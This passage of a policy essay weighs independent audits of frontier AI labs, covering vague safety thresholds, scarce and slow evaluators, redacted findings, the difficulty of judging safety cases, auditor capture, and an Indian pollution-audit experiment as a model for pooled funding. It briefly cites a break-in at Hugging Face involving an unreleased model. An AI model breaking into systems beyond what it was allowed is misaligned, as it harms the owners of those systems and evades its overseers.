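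OpenAI's proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or the evidence needed to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It also doesn't say who would review the evidence or who could order a pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes its present effect, since a lab could sign up without changing its plans. OpenAI's September call for mandatory independent assessment could fill part of the gap, but the company would still need to agree with its rivals on a numerical threshold and on who would judge whether a lab has passed it.

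### The case against outside judges

Few people can assess a frontier model, and many of them work for the labs. Anthropic calls its external reviews an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. The EU's Code excuses a provider from independent testing if it searched early for qualified evaluators but failed to appoint any. Money may help, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But training people will take time, and if the law requires audits before enough people are trained, many audits could be done by people who don't know what to look for.

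Reviews are also slow. METR published its November review 113 days after the cutoff date for the models in the August report. Since Anthropic may issue Risk Reports every three months, a review this slow could come out after the next report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators should work inside labs throughout development, because tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do such work, but the break-in did involve an unreleased model.

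Closer access leads to more secrecy about what reviewers find. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That aim is legitimate, and publishing the details might itself increase the risk, but readers have to trust METR's judgment instead of checking it.

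A more basic objection is that even an honest and well-informed judge may not know what a good argument looks like. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make judgments with no principled basis while under great pressure to let development continue, and companies could carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Westover also thinks that waiting to slow down until a release is dangerous may be too late.

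This objection applies at least as strongly to letting developers judge themselves, since they don't know how to make a safety case either and have more reason to accept a bad one. It is a better argument for a strict default. If nobody can tell whether a safety case is sound, the judge should reject it because the burden of proof hasn't been met. A reviewer who can't reject a case on those grounds adds little except reassurance.

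Designers know more about preventing capture than about preventing any other danger. Capture happens when a judge comes to serve the company it is supposed to check. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warns that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

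An experiment in Gujarat, India, supports the case for pooled funding. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo and colleagues found that environmental auditors whom factories chose and paid often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

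AI regulators could copy the random assignment and central fund fairly easily. Repeat measurements would be harder to copy because, while a second inspector can measure the same chimney again, two competent and honest reviewers may disagree about the same safety case.
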